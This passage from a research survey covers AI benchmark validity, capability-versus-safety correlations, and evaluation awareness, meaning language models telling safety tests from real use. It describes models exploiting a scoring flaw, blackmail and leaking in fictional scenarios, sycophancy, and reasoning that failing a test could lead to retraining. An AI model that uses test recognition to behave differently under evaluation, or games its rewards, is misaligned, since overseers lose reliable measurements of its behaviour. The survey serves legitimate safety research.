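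Ullman objected to Kosinski's claim about theory of mind only after a model had passed, so his revision fails on the first question. It does well on the other two because his altered stories exposed a shortcut and GPT-3.5 failed them. The revision was less effective against GPT-4, which still solved most of the tasks under stricter rules. A new test also has to measure the ability in question, and people also found altered stories like Ullman's hard.

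The skeptics' case is weak in mathematics. By early 2026, language models had solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this didn't change their view of the models. They said that the proofs mostly came from searching through and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

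The objection came after the results and didn't propose a new test. Recombining techniques is also a poor example of "another way", because human mathematicians do it too. The objection would need a standard for how much recombination is too much. Obscurity is a better explanation, since a problem that few people have tried may be easy. But it can't explain the proofs that followed that autumn, because the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' reason for discounting mathematical success therefore held for less than a year. They also doubted that models are reliable outside mathematics, and the proofs don't settle that.

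A new objection soon followed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the Riemann proof as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organizations confirmed it the next day. There was no paper for people to read. Alpöge first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was 60,000.

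De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, accept that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs, which a computer can check, as the gold standard. They suggest that the flood of such proofs from AI might lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal, a proof that people can understand and share. They have a good case that mathematicians have always wanted this, and the ideal suggests a clear test, which the Riemann code fails. But it doesn't explain how a system without mathematical ability could have found a correct proof. Whether people learn anything from a proof is a separate question from what its author can do. AI may also pass the test soon, since twelve days later Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in a five-page paper.

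### Lowering a criterion

People can also weaken a criterion because a system is impressive. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this has happened to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Some people now use it for high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

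They accuse Chen and his co-authors of the same thing. Those four start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for evidence at three levels, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes as Turing-test, expert and superhuman, and conclude that the best models have reached the first two. Daniel Story, a philosopher who commented on the *Daily Nous* report, pointed out that their definition refers to what humans can do, yet they call it bias to require control of a body, which is one of those things. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from general intelligence to AGI.

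Dropping a requirement for an ability can be justified if someone clearly has the ability without meeting the requirement. Chen and his co-authors use the example of Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence nobody doubted although he could barely move. His case is a good reason not to require physical skill, but a weaker reason to think a mind could develop without ever having had a body, since Hawking grew up with one.

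Money can also affect how strict a criterion people choose. Under the agreement Béchard describes, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Since October 2025, a panel of experts has had to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has done so. The panel will need a criterion that neither company can adjust to suit itself.

### Doing without the word

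Some researchers would rather use more specific terms than argue about broad ones. Nguyen suggests that disputes about intelligence would be clearer if each aspect of it had its own name. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend describing the specific capacities a system has demonstrated. They think the fluency of current models strengthens the ELIZA effect.

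Asking narrower questions can remove some of the disagreement about goalposts. In an exchange on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker considered whether critics move the goalposts when they keep finding new blunders in new models. He said the answer depended on whether the debate was about if people think the way these models do or about if making the models larger was the way to improve them. Aaronson separates what AI will be able to do from whether it will "truly think". When a reader insisted that GPT only seems to learn and interpret sentences, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilization.

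A new name doesn't always end an argument. Freire and colleagues describe a proposal to say that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Other scientists called it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit the models with even part of human knowledge. An ability such as "theory of mind" is narrower than "understanding", but researchers still have to test for it indirectly, and they disagree about those tests too.

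When we say that a student understands fractions, we also predict that she will cope with new problems, which we don't do by listing the problems she has solved. One broad term such as "understanding" may predict a model's behavior almost as well as a long list of abilities if those abilities rise and fall together. But if they vary independently, a model's score on one test is little help in predicting its scores on others, and it is better to name the abilities separately.

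## Whether tests of understanding measure anything beyond general capability

A test of understanding can help predict a safety-relevant trait, such as how often a model flatters its users, only if models score differently on the test, those differences track the trait, and the link holds among models of equal general capability. Larger and newer models do better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two tests are correlated to some extent. If capable models do well on a test of understanding and also flatter people more, the test will seem to predict flattery, but a math exam would predict it just as well.

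### How to calculate a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check for this. They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, so they measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. Their method has five steps:

1. Put the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks into a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
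2. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread.
3. Find the first principal component. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. They are the weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible.
4. Use each model's weighted total as its capability score.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, where higher means safer.

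Here is an invented example with four models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Standardized | Capability score | Safety test P | Safety test Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 40 | −1.4, −1.0 | −1.70 | 55 | 90 |
| B | 48 | 40 | −0.2, −1.0 | −0.85 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 52 | 60 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.85 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 64 | 60 | 1.4, 1.0 | 1.70 | 75 | 60 |

Both capability tests have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8. With two positively correlated tests, the first principal component always weights the standardized scores equally, at about 0.707 each. Model A scored 1.4 standard deviations below the mean on one test and 1.0 below on the other, so its capability score is 0.707 × (−1.4 − 1.0), or −1.70. The component captures (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 percent, of the variance in the standardized scores.

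Safety test P ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, except that B and C are swapped. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/60, or 0.8. On safety test Q, A and D are swapped instead, which gives 1 − 6 × 18/60, or −0.8. Both safety tests correlate strongly with capability, but on Q the more capable models are generally less safe.

### Tests of understanding inside the score

Ren and colleagues built their score from 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. Four began as tests of understanding. WinoGrande consists of paired pronoun questions. Models choose the most plausible continuation of a short description in HellaSwag, and the more likely cause or effect of an event in COPA. In LAMBADA, they predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

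The first principal component captured 70.8 percent of the variance in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78.3 percent among 27 base models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Among chat models, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.675. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815.

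WinoGrande correlated with the capability score at 0.89, COPA at 0.88, HellaSwag at 0.85 and LAMBADA at 0.80. These correlations are partly automatic, because each benchmark is part of the score. But the same is true of the medical questions, which correlated with it at 0.90. WinoGrande ranked the chat models of 2024 about as a medical exam did.

Capability scores still include tests of understanding. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 59 benchmarks into a single index covering 264 models. The benchmarks include WinoGrande, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, SuperGLUE and the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

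### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

This table gives Ren and colleagues' main results for chat models. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Ethical behavior in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
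| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Treating groups of people equally | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A company could therefore have raised its scores for human preference, ethics and truthfulness just by training a larger model. That model would probably also have been more sycophantic and known more about biological weapons. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as hard to misuse for safetywashing, because capability gains lower the score. But the WMDP score has a correlation of −0.88 with the general capability score, so general capability still predicts it very well.

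TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version mostly tests whether a model knows the right answer, though it is often used as a test of honesty. When models wrote their own answers instead, the correlation between truthfulness and capability was only 0.33. An honesty benchmark would have to check whether a model says what it believes, rather than whether its beliefs are correct.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of ethical knowledge rose with general capability, while scores on tests of propensities such as sycophancy did not. They warned against assuming that this pattern would always hold. Their strongest chat models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, so the results apply to models from early 2024, and developers have changed their training methods since.

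### Comparing equally capable models

These results don't show whether WinoGrande, or any other test of understanding, predicts sycophancy among equally capable models. A partial correlation can. If x is the test, y the trait and z general capability, the partial correlation is:

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

WinoGrande scores correlated with capability at 0.89, and sycophantic answers correlated with capability at 0.67. If WinoGrande scores correlated with sycophantic answers at a hypothetical 0.60, capability would account for nearly all of that seemingly strong correlation, because 0.89 × 0.67 is about 0.596. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, would be only about 0.01. If the correlation were instead 0.75, the partial correlation would be about 0.45, and WinoGrande would help predict sycophancy beyond what capability alone predicts.

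Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made this kind of comparison for AI agents, using models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two exams, one covering many school and university subjects and the other graduate-level science. Among 19 models, those that did less of the work in a set of harmful tasks also better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The partial correlation was 0.72. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that either predicts safety in general.

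None of these studies made the same comparison for a test of understanding. The best tests to use would be those whose scores correlate least with general capability, but most of the tests in this report either correlate closely with it or have too few published scores to tell.

### Is there still one general factor?

Newer studies still find a general factor among capability benchmarks, but their estimates of how much it explains differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, but retains three factors. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses only benchmarks created since 2023, the first component explains about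 half of the variance.

Differences in the tests, models and methods may explain much of this spread. Release dates also matter, because later models tend to score higher. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90 percent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77 percent after he adjusted for this trend. In people, one component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in mental test scores. Krakauer also suggests that the component in models has weakened since they began to reason before answering, but that part of his analysis includes only four models.

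Epoch AI found a small second component in test scores, beyond general capability, and called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models did better on agentic tasks, and worse on vision and math, than their general capability suggested. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the advantage in software engineering remained, while the gap in math might be closing.

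*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard to separate a general factor from factors specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The factor specific to an instruction-following test depended on how developers had tuned the model, and size had no clear effect on it. Propensities may be similar, since developers also shape them through tuning.

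Safety scores are harder to reduce to one number. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47 percent of the variance, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01, so no single test could predict both well.

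*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another, so the two labels didn't pick out separate abilities. By contrast, safety tests with the same label often disagreed. Models' accuracy on a popular test of social bias followed their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. In one question on the popular test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model could get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

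Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor from their comparisons, so that factor may explain why reasoning and knowledge looked so similar. Test format also affected the results. Tests that use a language model to grade free answers tended to agree with one another even when they were supposed to measure different things.

### Tests that every model passes

A test that every current model passes can't rank them. If all the scores are identical, their standard deviation is zero, so the second step of the capability calculation would divide by zero. The scores also can't be correlated with anything else.

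When models score close to the maximum on a test, small differences between their scores are mostly luck. On a test of 200 questions, two models that would each get 98 percent right in the long run will often finish a point or two apart. A ranking based on those differences will tend to correlate weakly with any trait, even if the ability being tested matters a great deal. Similarly, if every licensed driver has passed an eyesight test, an insurer can't use that fact to predict which of them will crash, though eyesight matters for driving.

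When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with one well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between those 11. Its partial correlation with the harmful-task test was 0.50. When the researchers averaged the results over three prompts, no model had the maximum score and the correlation rose to 0.72.

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 widely used benchmarks and defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

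The Winograd schemas, WinoGrande, GLUE and SuperGLUE can therefore do little to predict which of today's best models will behave badly. Their results for earlier models still hold, and they can still serve as a coarse filter, since a new model that failed them would stand out. Only tests on which current models' scores vary widely could help predict which of them will behave badly. Scores on the third version of ARC-AGI still varied widely in late 2026, as the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small showed.

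### Few independent models and no known mechanism

All these correlations come from fewer independent cases than there are models. Eight of the 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5. Many of the 4,000 leaderboard entries that Hardy and colleagues used were modified versions of a few base models. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping internet text, which may partly explain why their scores agree.

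Correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found that those better at recognizing harmless behavior by agents were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

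The correlation between capability and safe behavior can depend as much on which models are tested as on how many. Across 21 models, those with higher scores on the two exams tended to blackmail and leak secrets more in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behavior was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models. Among models from the same company, it was positive for some companies and negative for others, with an average of −0.14. Models with similar exam scores also behaved differently depending on who had developed them. A company's training methods may therefore predict some kinds of behavior better than a capability score does, though the researchers had only a few models from each company.

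Even a reliable correlation wouldn't explain why scores rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor may just be a proxy for model size. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, the capability score correlated at 0.965 with the computation used in training. But size can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy, because a larger network has no obvious reason to agree with its users.

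Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds until a developer stopped working on one ability or began training against one unwanted behavior. In a contingent world, a company could train its next model not to be sycophantic without making it less capable, and a capability score that had predicted sycophancy in earlier models would stop predicting it.

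## Situational awareness and what predicts it

In 2024, during a test of finding information in text, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came across a statement that didn't belong. It remarked, unprompted, that the statement might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the first anecdotal sign of evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use.

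### What the ability consists of

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions for calling a model situationally aware:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like itself.
2. It can recognize which of these stages it is in.
3. It knows that these facts apply to itself.

They explain the third condition with a story about the actor Brad Pitt. He wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. In the same way, a model could know everything about how companies test language models and never apply it, because it doesn't connect those models with itself.

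A model can also use this knowledge to choose what to do. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place this ability near the top of a five-level scale. A model at the lowest level can identify itself as an AI. At higher levels it can tell a test from real use, understand how developers trained it, and reason about how its answers will affect its own future. At the highest level it can predict its own behavior. In March 2026 the researchers judged that the best models had clearly reached the lowest level and were starting to reach the second.

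Berglund and colleagues restate their definition of situational awareness in terms of behavior that researchers could test, so a model could meet it without being conscious. A phone that dims its screen in a dark room also responds to its circumstances, and people don't take that as evidence that it has feelings.

A model can say true things about itself without being situationally aware. Developers reward chatbots for accurate statements about themselves, so "I am an AI language model" may be only a trained reply. It would be better evidence of situational awareness if a model used a fact about itself that nobody had mentioned.

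### Using facts that aren't in the prompt

Internet text includes papers and code that describe safety tests. A model trained on this text might later recognize one of the tests and recall how it works, even if the prompt doesn't name it. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning and consider it a building block of situational awareness.

To measure it, the researchers invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. Another said that Aardvark answers the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots answering. The researchers then asked a model to answer as Pangolin, without mentioning German, and checked which language it used. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

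After training on 300 copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described at most 6 percent of the time, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from its 2 percent without this training. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to combine one document saying that a company called Latent had released Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin speaks German. The best model got 9 percent right across all seven chatbots. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

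Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions almost perfectly, but accuracy in acting on them rose with model size. A test that only asked models to recite what they had learned would have missed this difference.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for their movie reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10 more. The prompt didn't mention German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin soon answered in German 88 percent of the time and averaged 9.16 points. A model trained on the same text without those documents never found the bonus and averaged about 0.95. Information about how a chatbot behaves had helped the first model exploit a flaw in its scoring.

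These experiments fall far short of showing that a model could outwit a safety test. The models already knew German, and most of their scores were low. The prompts also told them which chatbot to be, so, unlike Brad Pitt in the story, they didn't have to work out that a description applied to them. Berglund and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't imply a dangerous form of situational awareness.

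### Must better reasoning bring more awareness?

Sahoo and colleagues argue that developers can't improve a model's reasoning without risking an increase in its situational awareness. They reason as follows:

1. Valid rules of inference are the same for every subject. If P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true, whether P is about chemistry or about the model itself.
2. Training that improves a model's reasoning in general therefore also improves its reasoning about itself.
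3. Models already know some facts about themselves.
4. A model that draws more conclusions from those facts is more situationally aware.
5. So when general reasoning improves, situational awareness stays the same or rises, and it rises if the improvement is large enough.

In one example, a model has learned that safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions. When its user asks such questions, it infers that it is probably taking a safety test. It has also learned that developers retrain models that fail, so it infers that failing could lead them to change it.

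Sahoo and colleagues present the first of these inferences as a deduction, but it isn't valid. Even if every safety test has increasingly sensitive questions, many ordinary conversations may have them too. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a safety test, and that the questions become more sensitive in 80 percent of tests and 5 percent of other conversations. A conversation with increasingly sensitive questions then has about a 14 percent chance of being a test, so a good reasoner would conclude that it probably wasn't taking one. To judge more accurately, it would need to know more about how common tests are and what they look like.

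This is a problem for the fourth step, because drawing more conclusions makes a model more aware only if the conclusions are true. The second step is also doubtful, because a model may not apply a rule to every topic even if the rule is valid for all of them. For example, BERT could distinguish grammatical subjects from objects, but often didn't use that information when classifying whether one sentence followed from another.

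They also propose that three kinds of reasoning reinforce one another: deduction, generalizing from examples, and finding the best explanation. If δ stands for the improvement in each kind, the increase in awareness is proportional to:

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) − 1

Improving all three by 10 percent produces a gain of 0.331, slightly more than the 0.30 from improving one by 30 percent. But the formula is based on an assumption that the three reinforce one another, not on measurements.

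The conclusion is hard to test as stated because it allows awareness to stay the same after any improvement that isn't "sufficiently large", without defining how large that is. Researchers can still check whether models that reason better are also better at recognizing when they are being tested.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The most direct method is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. However, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question brings up the idea of testing. Using AUROC partly solves this problem, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, and the ranking doesn't change if the question makes the model more suspicious of all of them by the same amount. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't help if the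 question raises suspicion more for some transcripts than for others, and they also have to assume that the model answers honestly. They treat the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognize tests when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

A second method is to read the model's internal activity with a probe. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, each followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in another. They averaged the difference in the network's activity between the two copies to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the activity each one produced lay along it.

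The probe was tested on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark. Half resemble tests and half resemble real requests. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.816. Sorting the prompts by length gave only 0.584, and counting special characters gave 0.598, so neither feature alone explains the probe's result.

The third method is to look for remarks about testing in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This doesn't require asking the model about tests, but it misses whatever the model doesn't write down. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing between recognizing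 a test, saying so, and acting on it.

### Tuning, size and reasoning in 37 open models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts. The models had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

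| Difference between models | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.05 to +0.17 |
| Ten times as many parameters | about +0.07 |
| Reasoning mode switched on | less than 0.015 in either direction |

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In this comparison, it helped as much as making a model roughly 5 to 270 times larger.

The reasoning result comes from Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason in writing first. Reasoning made no significant difference at any model size, and Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher without it (0.714 compared with 0.701). This is evidence against a strong version of Sahoo and colleagues' argument, in which reasoning is the "critical missing ingredient" of situational awareness. It is weaker evidence against their formal conclusion, which allows for reasoning to make no difference. The models were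 also fairly small, and classifying a transcript tests only the second of the five levels. Reasoning might matter more for working out the consequences of a test result.

Instruction tuning helps, but it may improve a model's ability to answer questions more than its ability to recognize tests. A raw text predictor follows instructions poorly, so it could answer badly even if it contained the relevant information. Nayan and colleagues also used probes, on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. In the 11 pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen2 models that differed only in instruction tuning, the tuned model had the higher probe score in only 4.

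*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a clearer effect inside the network. The developers of the Olmo models publish copies from each stage of training, so researchers could follow the internal signal of evaluation awareness over time. Probes could already detect it when the models had only been trained to predict text. It grew stronger as the models trained on examples of good answers, then stayed about the same.

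### Does it grow with size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the probe method to 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness followed a power law with model size, which means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies it by the same factor. They suggested that the law could be used to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

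Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested this on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek used probes and direct questions on the same 400 prompts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0 |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2 |
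| | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5 |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0 |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5 |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0 |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0 |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8 |
| | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5 |

Neither model family that Manek tested at three or more sizes fits a power law. As model size increased, probe scores in Qwen 2.5 rose, fell and partly recovered, while those in Gemma 2 declined. With only 400 prompts, small differences such as the one between the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance, but the decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance.

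The two papers differ partly because they included different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis. Their appendix shows that its scores didn't rise with size, so including it would have weakened the trend. They said they left it out because its results were unusual and because of reports that it had seen benchmark questions in training. Those reports were about mathematics benchmarks, so Manek checked directly for contamination in the prompts about testing. Given the first 60 percent of a question, none of the models reproduced much of the rest, and Qwen reproduced no more than the others. This doesn't rule out every kind of contamination, but it removes the main reason for excluding Qwen.

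The remaining model families also had few sizes to compare, with five Gemma 3 models but only two from Llama 3.1 and one from GPT-OSS. A trend line through these models mostly compares one company's small models with another company's large ones.

The scoring could also have helped create a trend. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.3 counted as much as 0.7, and then took the best layer in each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so their best score tends to be higher by chance alone. Manek also took the best layer, which makes the falling scores in Gemma 2 more surprising.

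Asking models directly also gives conflicting results about the effect of size. On Manek's prompts, the largest Gemma 2 model performed close to chance and the smallest did best. But on Nayan's chat transcripts, the instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma 2 was among the best detectors. So the effect of size can depend on which test of evaluation awareness researchers use.

Size seems to be a better predictor on broader measures. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 models for several kinds of awareness. Scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better. The three highest scorers named, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Thinking, all reason before answering. But they are also larger or newer than many of the others, so their scores don't show how much the reasoning helped.

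### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

Many benchmarks look like exams, with a question and lettered answers, so a model could identify them by their layout alone. Nayan and colleagues checked for this shortcut with 5,733 prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose. Some were real requests written like benchmark questions, and others were test questions in casual language.

Most of the apparent awareness disappeared on the new prompts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so both did about as well as guessing. They classified almost every prompt in benchmark format as a test, including the real requests. Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest score on the new prompts, at 0.622.

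Rewording the prompts also changed the answers. After a neutral paraphrase, 13 of 36 models did significantly worse at recognizing tests. With harsher changes, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. A probe trained on the original prompts still separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues concluded that rewording had damaged the model's answers but not its internal representation of the difference between tests and real requests.

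That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the figure of 0.98 is reported for only one model, and a simpler type of probe on the same model did little better than chance. Second, the harshest changes also added a statement that the AI was being tested. Models then labeled more of the real requests as tests, which counted as a mistake, but a model that believed the statement would have given the same answer.

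Manek's table does show a gap between internal signals and answers. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest probe score but answers at chance, though 40 percent of its answers were unusable. Across all 11 models, the Spearman correlation between probe scores and correct answers is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. A company that relied on either measure could misjudge the other.

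Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Skill at spotting tests in chat transcripts, for example, correlated at −0.18 with skill on the prompts that controlled for format and at −0.11 with probe scores. These results don't support the idea that evaluation awareness is a single trait that one score could capture.

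The exception was that models better at spotting tests in chat transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the wording around those requests changed (a correlation of −0.79). With 15 comparisons, one would expect about one correlation to look significant by chance, but this one is too strong for chance to be a good explanation. It was still −0.77 after the researchers controlled for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone.

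This isn't clearly good news about situational awareness, because controlling for size doesn't control for general capability. Two models of the same size can differ a great deal in skill, and the more capable one might both classify transcripts better and be less misled by changes in wording. Nayan and colleagues didn't test for that. None of their six measures tested understanding, either, so we can't tell from them whether a criterion such as consistent use of concepts predicts evaluation awareness.

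Some evidence also suggests that models use the internal signal. When Nayan and colleagues changed it in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once, the model's answers about whether a prompt was a test changed, and so did its handling of harmful requests. Random changes of the same size had little effect. In three other models, changing the signal in only one layer made almost no difference.

### The most capable models

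Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are better than small open models at telling tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the study had nine frontier models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. Nguyen and colleagues report that the clues included testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. On the chat transcripts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.789, slightly below the human score of 0.819.

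Li and colleagues updated the method in 2026 with 746 transcripts, including newer safety tests and real coding sessions. They tried it on 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better within each company:

| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
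| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The Anthropic comparison partly reflects size, since Haiku is the company's small model and Opus its large one.

Details of the method can matter as much as the choice of model. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. GPT-5.4 almost never called the transcripts from one coding benchmark a test when asked about the motive behind them, but nearly always did when asked about their origin. It may have classified them as genuine programming tasks that someone had put in a benchmark, which is a reasonable description of many coding benchmarks.

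Models' judgments of how much a real conversation resembled real use also depended on which model had written the AI's side. In one comparison, every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Overall, the identity of the writing model explained 11 percent of the variation in these judgments, though it had nothing to do with whether the conversations were real.

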